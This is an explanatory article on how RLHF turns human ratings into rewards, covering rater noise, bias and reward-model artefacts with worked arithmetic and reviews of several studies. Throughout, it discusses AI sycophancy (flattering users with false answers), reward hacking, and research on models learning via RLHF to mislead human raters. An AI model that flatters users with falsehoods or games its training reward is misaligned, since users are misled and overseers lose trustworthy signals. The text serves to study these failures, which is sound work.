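# Human raters as the source of reward: noise, bias, and whether learning people's biases is reward hacking

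## From human ratings to a reward a machine can maximise

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Human raters compare answers that the system has produced. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict which answers raters prefer and scores them accordingly. The system is then trained to produce answers that score highly. OpenAI established the usual recipe with InstructGPT in 2022, and ChatGPT made the method famous.

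Suppose a user thinks a price that rises by 20% and then falls by 20% ends up where it began, and asks an assistant whether this is right. One answer reads, "No. 100 goes up to 120, and 20% off 120 leaves 96. You end up 4% below the start." The other reads, "Great instinct! You clearly have a feel for percentages, and yes, the two changes pretty much cancel out." A rater prefers the second answer, which is flattering but slightly wrong, to the accurate but blunt first one.

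The training data will record that choice but not the reason for it. The rater may never have done the sum, or may have done it, judged 4% too small to matter, and thought encouragement worth more to a nervous learner. Warmth is not a defect in itself. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025, revised September 2026) gives two replies to someone panicking about a presentation. One tells them to stop overthinking it, and the other calls the worry normal and suggests a single practice run. It is hard to fault a rater who prefers the kinder reply there, but in the percentage example the kinder reply also contains a false statement.

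Real raters do lean this way, though apparently not by much. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) examined comparisons that the AI company Anthropic had collected to make its assistant more helpful. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. The researchers described each pair of answers by 23 features and estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs made an answer somewhat more likely to win, all else equal, but so did truthfulness. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) looked at three collections of comparisons and found that preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average. Ties were common, the size of the effect varied between collections, and the largest margins often appeared where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Raters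 do sometimes reward flattering mistakes, then, but this isn't typical.

### Why people do the judging

Developers now avoid the problem where they can by scoring answers automatically. For instance, a program can check the final answer to a maths question. Developers call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and Lambert says much of the recent innovation has been in this area. RLHF is now one of several methods developers use on a language model after its initial training on text.

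Most requests can't be checked this way. Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and got two competent poems. No reference book can settle which poem is better, the way one can settle who is president of the United States. Even the percentage question is only partly checkable, because arithmetic can show whether the price returns to its starting point but not how gently to tell the user.

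Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, made the general case for learning a reward from people. They pointed out that games have scores but tasks like answering email or running a business do not, and that the objective in such tasks is available only indirectly, through what the user intends. They proposed splitting the problem, so that a reward model learns what to achieve and the system learns how to achieve it. The proposal assumes that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour.

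If judging a task is easier than doing it, people can train a system to do things they could not do themselves, whereas a system that copies demonstrations will typically not get far beyond its demonstrators. Leike and colleagues conceded that judging is not easier for some tasks, since a yes-or-no question can be as hard to judge as to answer, although they thought that asking for an explanation would make judging easier again. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) apply the same reasoning to language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians. They note that comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one, and that qualities like tone or politeness rarely have a single correct example to copy.

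The easier task still takes effort. A rater has to work out 20% of 120 to judge the percentage answers properly, but a rater in a hurry can choose without doing so.

### Collecting comparisons and fitting the reward model

RLHF normally starts from a language model that developers have trained to predict text and then fine-tuned on example answers, so it can already answer questions. This model (or a close relative of it) produces two or more answers to each prompt, and a rater marks which is better. Some interfaces also record how strong the preference is, on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale without ties. Developers usually discard the strength and keep only the winner. Meta used the strength when it trained Llama 2, then dropped it for Llama 3 because the benefit had shrunk.

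The winning answer only has to beat the alternative, and Lambert notes that both may be wrong. He also lists as an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should judge the answers to it. This matters for flattery, because someone else might be less swayed by praise for the user. Outsiders can seldom examine such choices. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has been released with all of its human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it.

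The reward model is usually a language model too, with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. To connect the numbers with the raters' choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If answers A and B have scores rA and rB, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. Now suppose that 70 raters in every 100 prefer the flattering answer, A, to the blunt one, B. Solving for the difference gives

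rA − rB = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

A 90% preference would correspond to a gap of about 2.2 between the two scores. The probability depends only on this gap, so adding 10 to both scores leaves it unchanged. A reward therefore has no natural zero, and a high score does not by itself mean a good answer.

Fitting the model means adjusting it until it assigns high probability to the choices raters made. For each comparison, developers compute a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the winning answer, and they minimise the average. With 70 votes for flattery and 30 against, a gap of zero gives an average loss of 0.69. A gap of 2 gives 0.73, because each of the 30 dissenting votes now adds a large loss. The average loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the gap is about 0.85, where the model reproduces the raters' split. The calculation contains no term for whether the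 price really returned to 100.

The formula also treats all raters as sharing one scale of quality. A 70–30 split might come from a hundred people who each mildly prefer the flattering answer and choose somewhat erratically, or from seventy people who always want encouragement and thirty who never do. The fitted gap is 0.85 either way. Liu and colleagues argue that the central difficulty is deciding whether to estimate an average over everyone, a separate score for each group or person, or some compromise that works across all of them.

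### Optimising the policy

The system being trained is called the policy. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to each possible output. Developers sample answers from the policy, score them with the reward model, and adjust the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers of early large systems mostly used proximal policy optimisation, an algorithm that keeps each adjustment small.

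Small adjustments can still add up to a large change. The reward model is an imperfect imitation of the raters, and a policy that moves far from its starting point may find outputs that score well only because of the imperfections. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for distance, so that training maximises

average reward − τ × KL(policy ‖ reference)

The reference is usually the fine-tuned model that training started from. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference's. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical, and it grows quickly when the policy favours outputs that the reference would almost never produce. The number τ sets the strength of the penalty.

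The policy that maximises this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the reference multiplied by exp(reward / τ). Practical algorithms aim at this policy but only approximate it. Suppose the flattering and blunt answers are equally likely at the start, and the flattering one has a reward 0.85 higher. If τ is 1, the odds become 7 to 3 in favour of flattery, so the policy flatters about as often as raters preferred it. If τ is 0.25, the odds become roughly 30 to 1. The ratings are the same in both cases, and only τ, which the developer chooses, is different.

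Some developers use direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model. They rearrange the exact solution so that the policy's own probabilities serve as the reward. Liu and colleagues point out that the method keeps the Bradley-Terry formula and its assumption that a single score lies behind the choices. It also uses the same choices, so the raters' errors pass directly to the policy.

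Best-of-N selection is simpler still and leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user sees the answer with the highest score. Suppose one in ten of the policy's answers is flattering, and the reward model always ranks a flattering answer first. With N = 8, the user gets a flattering answer 57% of the time (1 − 0.9⁸). Researchers often use best-of-N as a baseline for RLHF training. A related method, rejection sampling, fine-tunes the policy on the winning answers.

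### Target, human and trained reward

So far "reward" has meant the number that the reward model puts out. Judging whether training has gone well takes finer distinctions. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, an experiment on whether training makes answers more convincing without making them more correct, separated three rewards:

- The target reward, R*, is the score an output would get by whatever standard the training is really meant to serve. In their experiment the standard was correctness. They note that establishing it usually takes experts with no time limit, which costs too much for training on a large scale.
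- The human reward is the score that actual raters give, with their limits of time, knowledge and attention.
- The trained reward is the score that the reward model gives, and it is what training maximises. Developers use it because they cannot put a person in front of every answer that the policy produces during training.

Developers make both substitutions to reduce costs, but each introduces errors. The human reward differs from the target because raters are fallible. Wen and colleagues cite earlier findings that people rely on shortcuts, overlook subtle errors and approve of flawed answers that are assertive, sycophantic or long. The trained reward differs from the human reward because the model is fitted to a limited number of comparisons and has to extrapolate to everything else.

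An error can enter at either gap. If the target is accuracy, the error in the percentage example arose between the target and the human reward. The rater chose the false answer, and a reward model that predicted this rater perfectly would reproduce the mistake. Even if raters always did the sum, their comparisons could lead to a faulty reward model when the accurate answers happened to be longer, since the model might then reward length. Lambert mentions a case in which policies repeat rare tokens (words or fragments of words) because quirks in the reward model's training gave those tokens high scores. A rater can spot that kind of failure at a glance, but a flattering mistake is harder to catch because the rater may well like it too.

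Noise is random error in ratings that favours no particular kind of output. Rater bias is a systematic tendency to rate outputs higher for a feature that does not increase the target reward. An inherited bias is a reward model bias that matches the raters' bias in direction and size. A reward-model artefact is a reward model bias that raters do not share, or share much more weakly.

In the Bradley-Terry formula, statisticians often represent a rater's inconsistency by multiplying the reward gap between two answers by a number, β, which is small for erratic raters and large for reliable ones. As β falls towards zero, choices approach coin flips, but the probability of choosing the better answer never drops below 50%. A bias adds to one answer's reward, so it can make raters favour the worse answer. Suppose the blunt answer is better by 0.5 on the target reward, but raters give the flattering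 answer an extra 1.35 for its praise. The flattering answer then leads by 0.85, and raters choose it 70% of the time. (The two components are invented for illustration; the data would show only their combined effect.) Collecting more ratings averages out noise, but it doesn't remove a bias and only makes the estimate of the biased reward more precise.

Whether the 1.35 is a bias depends on the target. Suppose a policy has trained on thousands of comparisons like the percentage example and now flatters its users. It has learned correctly if the target is the human reward, since raters preferred the flattering answers, but if the target is accuracy it has learned the wrong thing, and further training on the same data would not fix that. Inspecting the policy's workings would not settle which judgment is right. A target that gave some weight to encouragement, or one based on what raters would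 have chosen after doing the sum, might lead to a different judgment. Researchers therefore disagree about whether such a case is reward hacking, which means scoring higher on the reward used in training while doing worse, or no better, by the intended reward.

Three questions follow. How much of the raters' error and bias passes into reward models and the systems trained on them, and how much error and bias does the fitting add? Can anyone tell a bias from a real preference when the only evidence is people's choices? Should the target be the choices people make, the choices they would make on reflection, or a standard that does not depend on any one person's choices?

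## Studies of raters: error, disagreement and shared biases

Raters' choices can depart from the target reward before anyone fits a model to them. Researchers can compare raters with one another to measure how consistent they are, or with an outside standard, such as a careful fact-check, to measure how often they are right. Raters can agree and still be wrong, as when two of them overlook the same false claim.

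### How far raters agree

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, made both comparisons. They recruited native English speakers through Prolific, a website for paid research tasks, and showed them pairs of answers to the same prompt. The prompts asked for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to advice. One group of raters gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group checked the same answers for ten kinds of error, such as refusing a reasonable request, repeating a point or stating something false. Four language models produced most of the 900 answers, and people wrote the rest.

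To measure agreement, the researchers collected five sets of judgements on 200 of the pairs. They used Gwet's AC1, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. It ranged from 0.94 for refusals to 0.64 for factual errors. Refusals are easier to spot than factual errors, which raters were asked to check by looking claims up on Wikipedia or Google. Raters were paid £0.60 per pair and their median pay came to more than £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes checking both answers for ten kinds of error.

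Few of these raters were clicking at random. To test their attention, the researchers sometimes replaced one answer in a pair with an answer to a different prompt, and raters scored the misplaced answer lower more than 97% of the time. But the raters also shared a mistake. They marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in the misplaced answers, even though an off-topic answer can still be accurate and the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a quick overall impression and let it influence how they judge each detail.

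These agreement figures are for error marks, but reward models usually learn from choices between answers. How well anyone can predict those choices provides less direct evidence of agreement.

### Labels that look wrong

Models often fail to predict which answer raters chose in HH-RLHF, the comparisons that Anthropic collected to make its assistant helpful and harmless. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten language models on the task, and none reached 0.74 on ROC-AUC, a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, a statistical model built from 23 features of the answers predicted the rater's choice in 71.3% of comparisons it was not trained on. A reward model with 52 billion parameters had reached about 72% after training on the same data.

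Raters' mistakes are an obvious suspect. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran Cleanlab, a program that looks for mislabelled data, on five widely used collections:

| Collection | Who judged | Labels | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 6.09% |
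| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

The percentages that Pan and colleagues call estimated noise ratios are the shares of labels that the program flags as unlikely, using a classifier fitted to the data. They are not error rates, because a label may be unlikely not only when a rater slipped but also when the two answers were almost equally good or the rater has an unusual taste. Suppose 60% of people prefer one kind of answer and 40% prefer another, and a collection records one person's choice for each of many such pairs. Then about 40% of the labels go against the majority even though nobody has made a mistake.

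The format of the data may matter too. HelpSteer's raters gave each answer its own score for helpfulness, from 0 to 4. HH-RLHF consists of comparisons, so a winning answer is only known to be better than its rival. Pan and colleagues fit reward models to single answers. If they split each comparison into one good answer and one bad answer before running the program, a decent answer that lost to an excellent one would count as bad, and a classifier given only that answer would assign the label a low probability. That could explain a good part of the difference between 4% and 39%, so HelpSteer's raters were not necessarily ten times as careful.

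Some of the unpredictability also comes from the prediction models. When Oprea and Bâra gave the models four measurements alongside the text (the answer's length, its toxicity, whether it refused, and how closely it resembled the prompt in meaning), the best ROC-AUC rose to 0.84. Random slips by raters can't explain the prediction errors that better models remove.

A more serious limitation of such a program is that it can't detect an error that most raters share. If nearly everyone prefers the longer answer even when it is worse, the classifier learns to predict that choice and doesn't flag the biased labels. The labels it does flag will include those of the few raters who chose correctly. This would affect training, because the method Pan and colleagues propose leaves out a share of the data equal to the estimated noise, which for HH-RLHF is almost two-fifths.

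They tested the method on HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF by flipping labels at random and checking how well the reward model could predict the original ones. The method performed well. On HelpSteer, raising the share of flipped labels from 5% to 20% increased the average squared error only from 0.056 to 0.063. But they treated the original labels as correct, so a reward model that had learned every bias the raters shared would also do well on this test.

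### Why slips and biases behave differently

Suppose 80% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and 20% of the labels are then flipped at random, as if raters had pressed the wrong button. A will win 68% of the comparisons, with 64% coming from raters who preferred A and whose labels weren't flipped (0.8 × 0.8) and 4% from raters who preferred B and whose labels were flipped (0.2 × 0.2). In the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75, but A still has the higher reward, as it would at any flip rate below 50%. A developer who knew the flip rate could recover the original 80%.

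Suppose A is better by 0.5 on the target reward, but B is longer and raters give it a bonus of 0.8 for length. B then leads by 0.3, so A wins only 43% of comparisons. In a sample of ten comparisons, A will still win a majority by luck about one time in five. This happens about one time in twenty with a hundred comparisons, and practically never with a thousand.

Asking several people to judge each pair has the same limits. If five raters each choose wrongly 30% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong 16% of the time. If a shared bias makes each of them wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 68% of the time. Voting is more accurate than a single rater when the typical rater is right more often than wrong, and less accurate otherwise.

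Slips can also turn into a bias if they fall mainly on one quality. Suppose raters value truth at 1.39 and warmth at 1.0, so a cold true answer should beat a warm false one by 0.39. Raters always notice warmth, but truth is hard to check, and they get 20% of their judgements about it backwards. In comparisons where only truth differs, these errors shrink its apparent value to 0.75. A reward model that learns the two values from separate comparisons and adds them up will then put the warm false answer ahead by 0.25, even though the raters all valued truth more than warmth.

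The overall scores that Hosking and colleagues collected fit this pattern. They estimated how much each kind of error lowered an answer's score, and found that refusals lowered it most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the user's request lowered it much less, although either can ruin an answer. Raters also agreed most about refusals and least about factual errors.

The estimate may understate how much factual errors affect scores, though, because it relates one group of raters' scores to another group's error marks. If those marks are unreliable, the calculation will give factual errors a low weight however much people care about facts. The researchers' next experiment suggests that the marks were very unreliable.

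### Confident answers hide their errors

Hosking and colleagues had language models answer prompts in five styles. The model received either no special instruction or a hidden one, which told it to sound unsure, to sound authoritative, to use simple words, or to use complex ones. The raters saw only the answers, 1,500 of them in total. The researchers then carefully checked a sample of 300 for each kind of error, to estimate how many errors there really were. The table gives the share of answers with a factual error, leaving out answers in which the model refused to help:

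| Style | Found by raters | Found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Even if every mark the raters made was correct, they caught at most about 57% of the false answers in the unsure style, 21% with no instruction, and 9% in the authoritative style. The researchers found about twice as many false answers in the authoritative style as in the unsure one, while the raters found less than a third as many. Raters also missed more misrepresentations of the user's request when the answer sounded authoritative. Complex vocabulary did not have this effect, as raters caught roughly a fifth to a quarter of the false answers whether the words were simple or complex.

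The sample behind the right-hand column is small. Three hundred answers divided among five styles leaves about 60 for each, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% amounts to two or three answers. That is too small to show that an authoritative style makes models less accurate. The difference between raters and researchers is much larger and less likely to be due to chance. Part of the effect may come from length. The unsure answers tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims, so raters had less to check and also more reason to be suspicious.

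Pooling the marks also makes the raters look worse than they may have been individually. Four people judged each answer, and the published figure follows the majority, so an error that only one person noticed is not counted. Suppose each rater independently catches 30% of false answers. Three or more will catch the same one only 8% of the time, and exactly two will catch it 26% of the time. If a tie counts as half, the pooled figure is about 22%, close to the result for answers written with no special instruction. Adding raters would not help here either, because as long as most raters miss an error, a larger panel will more reliably outvote the few who spot it.

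Raters' priorities also depended on what they did before scoring. People who had checked an answer for errors gave overall scores that followed the errors more closely than the scores of people who had done no checking. A developer can therefore change what raters reward by changing what they do first. This may not help raters catch more false claims, since the people who missed most of the errors above had been asked to look for them.

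The raters trusted the authoritative style and also tended to rate assertive answers as better, with a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and overall quality across all the answers. The researchers point out that people may like an answer because it sounds sure, or may hear a good answer as more sure of itself. Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers got similar quality scores. The researchers treat this as preliminary evidence about what RLHF does, because those models differ from Llama 2 in many other ways.

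### Agreement with the user

An answer can also win a rater over by taking the user's side. The comparisons analysed in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* give the most direct estimate of how much this counts in real training data. The researchers drew 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. For each pair they asked GPT-4 which answer was more truthful, which was more polite, which agreed better with the beliefs the user had stated or implied, and so on through the list of features. Each feature φ was scored +1 if the first answer had more of it, −1 if the second did, and 0 for a tie. They then fitted

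P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …)))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the difference in reward split into parts. Each α is how much reward raters seem to attach to a feature when the other features are equal. The researchers started by assuming that every α was near zero, so that only features with clear support in the data would get a noticeable value.

No single feature changed the chance of winning from 50% by more than about 6 percentage points. A 56% chance corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.24, far smaller than the 0.85 in the percentage example. Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest features when the researchers left out parts of the data or dropped other features from the calculation, but in some of these checks an authoritative tone predicted raters' choices better. This agrees with what Hosking and colleagues found using a different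 method.

Some of this effect may not be a fault, because users are often right and raters should prefer an answer that agrees with a correct belief. The calculation holds truthfulness constant to allow for this, but it measures truthfulness by GPT-4's opinion of which answer was more truthful. If GPT-4 failed to notice that a user was right, the calculation would attribute some of the effect of truthfulness to agreement. The analysis shows a small average lean towards agreement in one large collection, but it doesn't show how often that lean led raters to choose a worse answer.

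The researchers therefore ran a test in which they knew, or thought they knew, which answer was worse. They assembled 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space, and imagined a user stating each one and asking for a comment. Each misconception had two answers, one that corrected the user and explained the mistake and one that defended the misconception. For the sun, the second answer claimed that NASA's cameras use filters that make the sun look white. Five raters judged each pair, which gave 1,330 choices.

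Raters usually preferred the correction, but they did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had almost no instructions and were not allowed to look anything up. To produce the false answers, the researchers told a model to deceive people subtly, sampled 4,096 attempts for each misconception, and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. They describe no such selection for the corrections. The test is therefore closer to what raters might face after a system has been trained hard to score well on a reward model than to ordinary rating work.

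The test also measures something slightly different from a taste for flattery. The raters were not the users who held the misconceptions, so the false answers did not flatter them. A rater who chose the story about NASA's cameras probably just believed it. The researchers expected independent judges to be more reliable than the users. If they were right, the test understates how often people would prefer to hear that their own mistakes are correct.

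The decline in raters' accuracy on the hardest misconceptions may be less steep than it looks, because some of these statements may be true, and raters who accepted a defence of them may have been right. The researchers measured difficulty by asking Claude 2, one of Anthropic's models, how likely each statement was to be true, and counted a misconception as hard if the model rated it plausible. Any statement that was true or defensible would therefore tend to end up in the hardest group. That group includes the claims that vegan diets can prevent chronic disease and that "we are in the midst of a sleep loss epidemic", which some experts would defend. One of the researchers checked the list with web searches and GPT-4, but they acknowledge that some of the statements may be factual.

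### Tired or distressed raters

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that the same person may judge differently after hours of stressful work. They propose that raters who have read a lot of distressing material will start to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation, and postpone practical advice. If so, a reward model would learn this preference and apply it to everyone.

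Their argument about why such an effect might survive in a large dataset is simple. Let p₀ be the share of raters who would ordinarily prefer the comforting answer, f the fraction of judgements made under strain, and δ the change that strain produces in the preference. The data will then show

p = p₀ + f × δ

If raters are evenly split without strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, that answer wins 53% of the time when a fifth of the judgements come from strained raters. This creates a reward gap of about 0.12. A lasting shift in one direction is a bias, whereas moods that pushed choices in random directions would have an average δ of zero and only add noise.

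Raters often work for the same contractor under the same conditions, so their states may be correlated. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a formula from survey statistics to show how this reduces the information in the data. If raters work in groups of n and the correlation within a group is ρ, the effective number of raters is the actual number divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the average bias harder to measure but no larger. It can also make quality checks based on agreement fail, because people under the same strain may all be biased in the same direction.

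These numbers are all illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present their proposal as a hypothesis and report no measured effect on raters. The evidence that this kind of work causes psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, where people screen violent and abusive material. Much less is known about people who compare chatbot answers. They plausibly experience some of the same strain, since the same contractors may supply both kinds of worker, but nobody has shown that it changes which answers they prefer.

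If the hypothesis is right, they say, a rater's preference for comforting answers should grow as the rater sees more distressing material, even after controlling for the topics of the prompts, the models being compared and changes in the instructions. If preferences stay stable under those controls, the hypothesis loses support. Checking this requires records of individual raters over time, which companies keep private.

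Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan a pilot study that would compare three training stages of an open model, Tülu 3, on 200 prompts and measure how quickly and how strongly the answers validate the user's feelings. A clear difference between the stages would show that the measurements work, but it would be weak evidence about raters, because a model might also become more comforting through deliberate design or different training data. To test directly whether stress affects people's judgments, the researchers recommend a controlled experiment, subject to ethical review, in which people judge answers under neutral and stressful conditions.

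### Where the standard comes from

Their hypothesis also depends on the choice of standard, because they treat an unstrained rater's judgement as the baseline and any departure from it as distortion. But suppose the two answers are to someone whose mother has just died. A rater who has spent the day reading about grief may give more weight to comfort than a rested colleague would, and it isn't clear that the rested colleague is the better judge. An experiment could show that strain changes people's choices without showing which choices were right.

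When the disagreement is about facts, researchers can use a standard that few people would dispute. Hosking and colleagues compared raters with a careful fact-check, and nearly everyone would call it an error to miss a false claim because the answer sounded confident. It is harder to classify the preference for confident answers itself. When the researchers asked one model how to make sloe gin and told it to sound unsure, it replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and described how to make ordinary gin. A rater who preferred a confident recipe for sloe gin might have been swayed by the tone or might have wanted the recipe. The correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and quality mixes both kinds of reason, and a fact-check can't show how much a confident tone is worth when the facts are right.

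Raters' preference for length may also reflect what users value. Hosking and colleagues found that raters preferred longer answers until the answers became repetitive. In the arithmetic above, the 0.8 bonus for length was a bias only because we assumed that length had no value. If users value the extra detail at 0.8, the longer answer is better, and raters who choose it 57% of the time are reporting the target reward correctly.

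## Controlled tests of reward models: which biases come from people

A reward model that gives long answers high scores may have learned this from raters, or the tendency may have another source. Ordinary comparisons can't show which, because a longer answer usually differs from its rival in other ways too, such as covering more of the question. Researchers therefore create pairs of answers that differ, as nearly as possible, in a single feature, then score both with the reward model and ask people to choose between them. A similar preference in the model and the people suggests that the model inherited the bias, while a preference found only in the model is an artefact of the reward model.

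In the percentage example, the flattering answer was also false, so a rater's choice reflected both flattery and accuracy. In a controlled pair, both answers would state that the price ends up 4% lower, and only one would add "Great instinct!"

### Changing one feature at a time

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, ran this test on five features: length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For the first three, they used 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For flattery, they generated 100 questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they used 100 questions about research on language processing, where a vague answer is plainly worse.

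GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote its answer to add the feature, and then rewrote that version to remove it. Rewriting can leave other traces, such as smoother prose, so the researchers compared the two rewrites instead of comparing one with the original. In one example, the plain answer says that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure, and the jargon version says that it "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis".

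Four reward models scored the pairs. They were built on language models of different sizes but all trained on the same collection of comparisons, called Skywork. The researchers also used three language models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) as judges, asking them which answer was better. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves, because the questions called for expertise, and recruited raters through Prolific for the rest.

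They used two measures:

- Skew is the share of pairs in which the version with more of the feature wins.
- Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model and the human majority choose differently.

A model's skew should ideally match the human skew, which need not be 50%. Measuring miscalibration is also necessary, because a model and a group of people could each choose the flattering version in half the pairs and still disagree about every pair.

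### Where models and people part ways

Lists were the clearest case of a shared preference. The reward models scored the version with a list higher in 89.5% of pairs, people chose it about equally often, and the two disagreed in no more than about 15% of cases. For length, the models favoured the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, but people chose it in only 33.7%. GPT-4o's instructions were to make the answer longer and change nothing else, which almost guarantees padding, so raters may still like longer answers when the length adds detail.

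The reward models and people disagreed most often about jargon and vagueness, in over 50% of pairs for each. The models chose the vague version about 61% of the time. They chose the jargon-filled version in 47.5% of pairs, while people chose it in only 20.9%. If the models' choices were unrelated to people's, those two rates would produce disagreement in 49% of pairs (0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209). The models therefore did no better than chance at predicting which jargon-filled answers people would accept. The result for lists is also less impressive by the same calculation, because two unrelated judges who each chose the list 89.5% of the time would disagree in only 19% of pairs.

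For flattery, people's skew was about 50%, so they had no overall preference for the reward models to inherit. The models' skew was slightly lower. GPT-4o had instructions to make the answers agreeable without going over the top, and stronger praise might have moved people in either direction. With 100 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, which could also hide the small preference for agreement found in studies of raters. Despite the similar averages, the models and the human majority disagreed on 40.6% of the pairs.

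The language models acting as judges chose the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, a much stronger preference than people's. Developers often use such judges in place of raters, and doing so on these pairs would introduce a bias towards flattery that the raters didn't have.

The human majorities were firmer for some biases than for others. The agreement rates that Bharadwaj and colleagues publish imply that all three raters chose the same version in 57% of the usable vagueness pairs, 42% of the list pairs, 32% of the jargon pairs, 22% of the flattery pairs and 16% of the length pairs. Three people choosing at random would agree 25% of the time. A different set of raters might well have produced different majorities on flattery and length, so part of the measured disagreement is probably noise in the human judgements. The results for vagueness and jargon are more secure, although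 the people who designed the test made the vagueness judgements.

The rewrites don't isolate the features perfectly. In the published example for vagueness, the specific answer is ordinary prose, while the vague one uses labelled headings. A reward model that strongly prefers lists might favour the vague version for its layout. The answers are also all in English and from one language model, and each responds to a single question, so the tests may miss biases that appear in longer conversations or other styles of writing.

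### How a feature comes to stand for quality

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork data to find out where these preferences came from. When only one answer used a list, that answer won 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. A reward model trained on these choices could therefore learn to favor both features.

In the controlled pairs, however, having more of a feature correlated on average at −0.12 with people's choices and at +0.36 with the reward models' scores, across the five features. Lists were an exception, because people liked them even more in the controlled pairs than in the training data. Jargon shows the problem better, since people chose the response with more jargon slightly more than half the time in the training data but only about a fifth of the time in the controlled pairs.

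Both results can be true of the same raters. Suppose they add 1.5 to an answer's score for accuracy and subtract 0.5 for jargon. When two answers are equally accurate, the one with jargon wins only 38% of the time. But suppose experts write most of the answers with jargon, so the answer with jargon is more accurate in 70% of ordinary comparisons and less accurate in the other 30%. It then scores 1.0 higher than its rival in the first group and 2.0 lower in the second, so it wins 55% of comparisons overall. A reward model that could detect jargon but not accuracy would add 0.19 to an answer's score for jargon, even though every rater disliked it.

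The raters in this example judged well, and the model learned a pattern that really is in their choices. Its bonus for jargon is an artefact, because the raters don't share it. It is not an exploit, because no policy has yet searched for answers that take advantage of it, though optimisation can later enlarge such a bonus. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help. Correcting the model requires comparisons that include accurate answers without jargon or inaccurate answers with it.

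This is a plausible account of the Skywork results, but other explanations remain. Different people judged the ordinary and controlled pairs, and their tastes may have differed. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that a feature becomes more noticeable when it is the main difference between two answers, which could make people react to it more strongly. They also describe the training labels as human choices, but Skywork merges several datasets made in different ways, and not every label in such a mixture comes from a rater. Asking the same people to judge both kinds of pairs would help separate these explanations.

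### Biases from the base model

Some biases come from the language model that developers turned into the reward model, not from the raters or the comparisons. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of that base model affects the rewards in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They asked value-laden questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as a reply. An earlier study had looked at two reward models that the same developer trained on the same comparisons. It found that the one built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to versions of "Love", while the one built on Meta's Llama favoured "Freedom".

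The researchers then trained their own reward models from the Llama and Gemma base models, using the same data and settings for both. The Llama version ranked words about achievement higher, while the Gemma version favored words about relationships. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training and then stayed roughly constant. It took about 100,000 comparisons to reduce the gap substantially, and a reward model trained from a third base model, Qwen, still differed from both after that many. Another developer's pair of reward models had a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, though the method used to train them was designed to preserve more of the base model.

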